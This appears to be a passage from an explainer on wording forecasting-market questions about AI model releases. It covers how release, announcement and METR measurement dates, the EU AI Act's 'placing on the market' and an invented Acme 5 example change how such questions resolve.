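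Polymarket had a reasonable case. Anthropic placed Fable 5 in the Mythos class, and many traders probably cared more about when the public would get a model of that kind than about its name. According to Polymarket Guide, voters also consider how a reasonable participant would have understood a market when it opened.

But the traders who objected read the original text more accurately. "The same model" is a narrower test than "the same class", and Polymarket widened the test only after the event it was judging. For the next model in the series, Polymarket included the wider clause in the rules from the start, according to Polymarket Explorer (2026).

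Fable 5 was also available only briefly before Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, after a directive from the US government, according to the rules of a market on its restoration (Polymarket Explorer, 2026). The earlier bet still resolved Yes because its rules required a release by a certain date but set no minimum time for the model to stay available.

### Announcements and published measurements

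Some forecasting questions don't require public access. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A laboratory that built such a system in January, tested it in March and announced it in June would meet all three conditions in June, even if it never sold the system. A model like o3-preview, which OpenAI announced but never released, could settle a question worded like this.

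A question that resolves on an announcement is better for learning what laboratories can build. However, outsiders may have to trust the developer's reported results. If the question requires public access, independent testers can check the model, but a laboratory may delay the answer by keeping its best system private for months.

Other questions depend on a measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has asked what the best 80% time horizon will be by the end of 2026. This is a stricter measure than the usual 50% horizon. METR has to test a model before it can publish a horizon, so each result has at least three dates: when the model was released, when METR tested it, and when METR published the result.

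The table gives two invented examples. METR publishes Model A's result 77 days after the model's release, the same delay as for Gemini 3 Pro. It tests Model B before that model's release, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test | 5 January 2027 | 10 December 2026 |
| Public release | 17 November 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| METR publishes the result | 2 February 2027 | 12 January 2027 |

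If the forecasting question goes by release date, only Model A counts for 2026, while going by test date would count only Model B. If the question requires METR to publish by 31 December, neither counts, and an older model keeps the record.

A forecast can change a good deal depending on whether the question goes by a model's release date or by the date METR published its result. If METR always published 77 days after release, the results it had published by 31 December would cover only models released by 15 October. If the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR's 50% horizon has since 2023, it grows by a factor of 2^(77/131), or about 1.5, in those 77 days. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that the question went by release date would expect a horizon about 50% too long.

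A question about a measurement should also state which version of the result counts. METR's correction of March 2026 was large enough to move a model across a threshold. Polymarket allows for revisions in its earthquake markets by waiting 24 hours and then using the latest figure. METR's corrections can take months, so a fixed date for reading its data would work better.

### "Placing on the market" in EU law

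The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a similar event called "placing on the market", which means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

Announcing a model without supplying it therefore isn't enough, but offering a free preview can be. The definition doesn't mention the general public, so selling a model to a few approved European companies could arguably count, although Polymarket would call that private access. The date also depends on the place. A company that launches a model in the United States in July and in the EU in September places it on the EU market in September.

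The date a model is placed on the EU market determines when its provider has to comply with the EU AI Act. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the 2024 text gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before the duties began. Gemini 2.5 Pro became stable on 17 June 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If both reached EU customers on those dates, Google got the two extra years for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 did not qualify because it came out five days after the duties began. A company that relies on these dates should check the consolidated text for later amendments.

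In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company's further training of a model as part of that model's life. Two snapshots that need separate entries in a dataset may therefore count as one model under EU law, with a single date when it was placed on the market.

### A model question

The following question concerns an invented company, Acme, and its next model, Acme 5.

> Will Acme release Acme 5 between 1 January and 31 March 2027, inclusive? All dates and times are in California time. The release date is the first day on which any adult in the United States can use Acme 5 through Acme's own app or API, free or at the listed price, without needing an invitation, an approval or a place on a waiting list. A preview or beta can count. Acme 5 means the first snapshot that meets this condition under the name Acme 5 or the ID `acme-5`, with or without a date or the word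 "preview" added. Smaller versions, such as Acme 5 Mini, don't count. A model with a different name counts only if Acme states by noon on 7 April 2027 that it is the same snapshot as Acme 5. The sources are Acme's API changelog and its launch announcement, as they stand at that deadline. If they conflict, the changelog takes precedence. Later edits to the sources or a later withdrawal of the model don't change the answer.

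The question uses California's date because Acme, in this example, works there and dates its changelog by local time. The extra week only allows time for evidence to appear. A model that comes out at 10 p.m. on 31 March counts even if Acme doesn't record it until 2 April, but one that comes out on 1 April doesn't.

If Acme announces the model on 28 March, gives selected organisations access that day and reaches all subscribers on 2 April, the answer is No. OpenAI planned a similar staged release. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), dated 3 September 2026, quotes its plan to start with "a limited set of organizations" and add paying users "over the coming days". Even if a tenth of Acme's subscribers had the model by 31 March, the answer would still be No, because a new subscriber couldn't be sure of getting it. Under Bayesian's wording, the answer would probably have been Yes.

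Suppose Acme opens a public preview on 15 December 2026, then releases a revised snapshot on 10 February 2027 and declares it generally available. The answer is again No, because the first public snapshot came out before the period began. The rules that ClearMarket reproduces would count the February release, because it is a general-availability release. Whoever runs the Acme question should close it in December, since nothing that happens later can change the answer.

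The hardest case is a change of name. On 20 March Acme releases a model called Birch to everyone, describes it as "Acme 5-class" and says it has limited the model's hacking abilities. The answer is No unless Acme also states that Birch is the same snapshot as Acme 5. Under this wording, the traders who bet against a Mythos release by 9 June would have won. Someone who wanted to know when the public would get a model as capable as Acme 5 may find this too strict, and would do better to ask about a score on a named benchmark.
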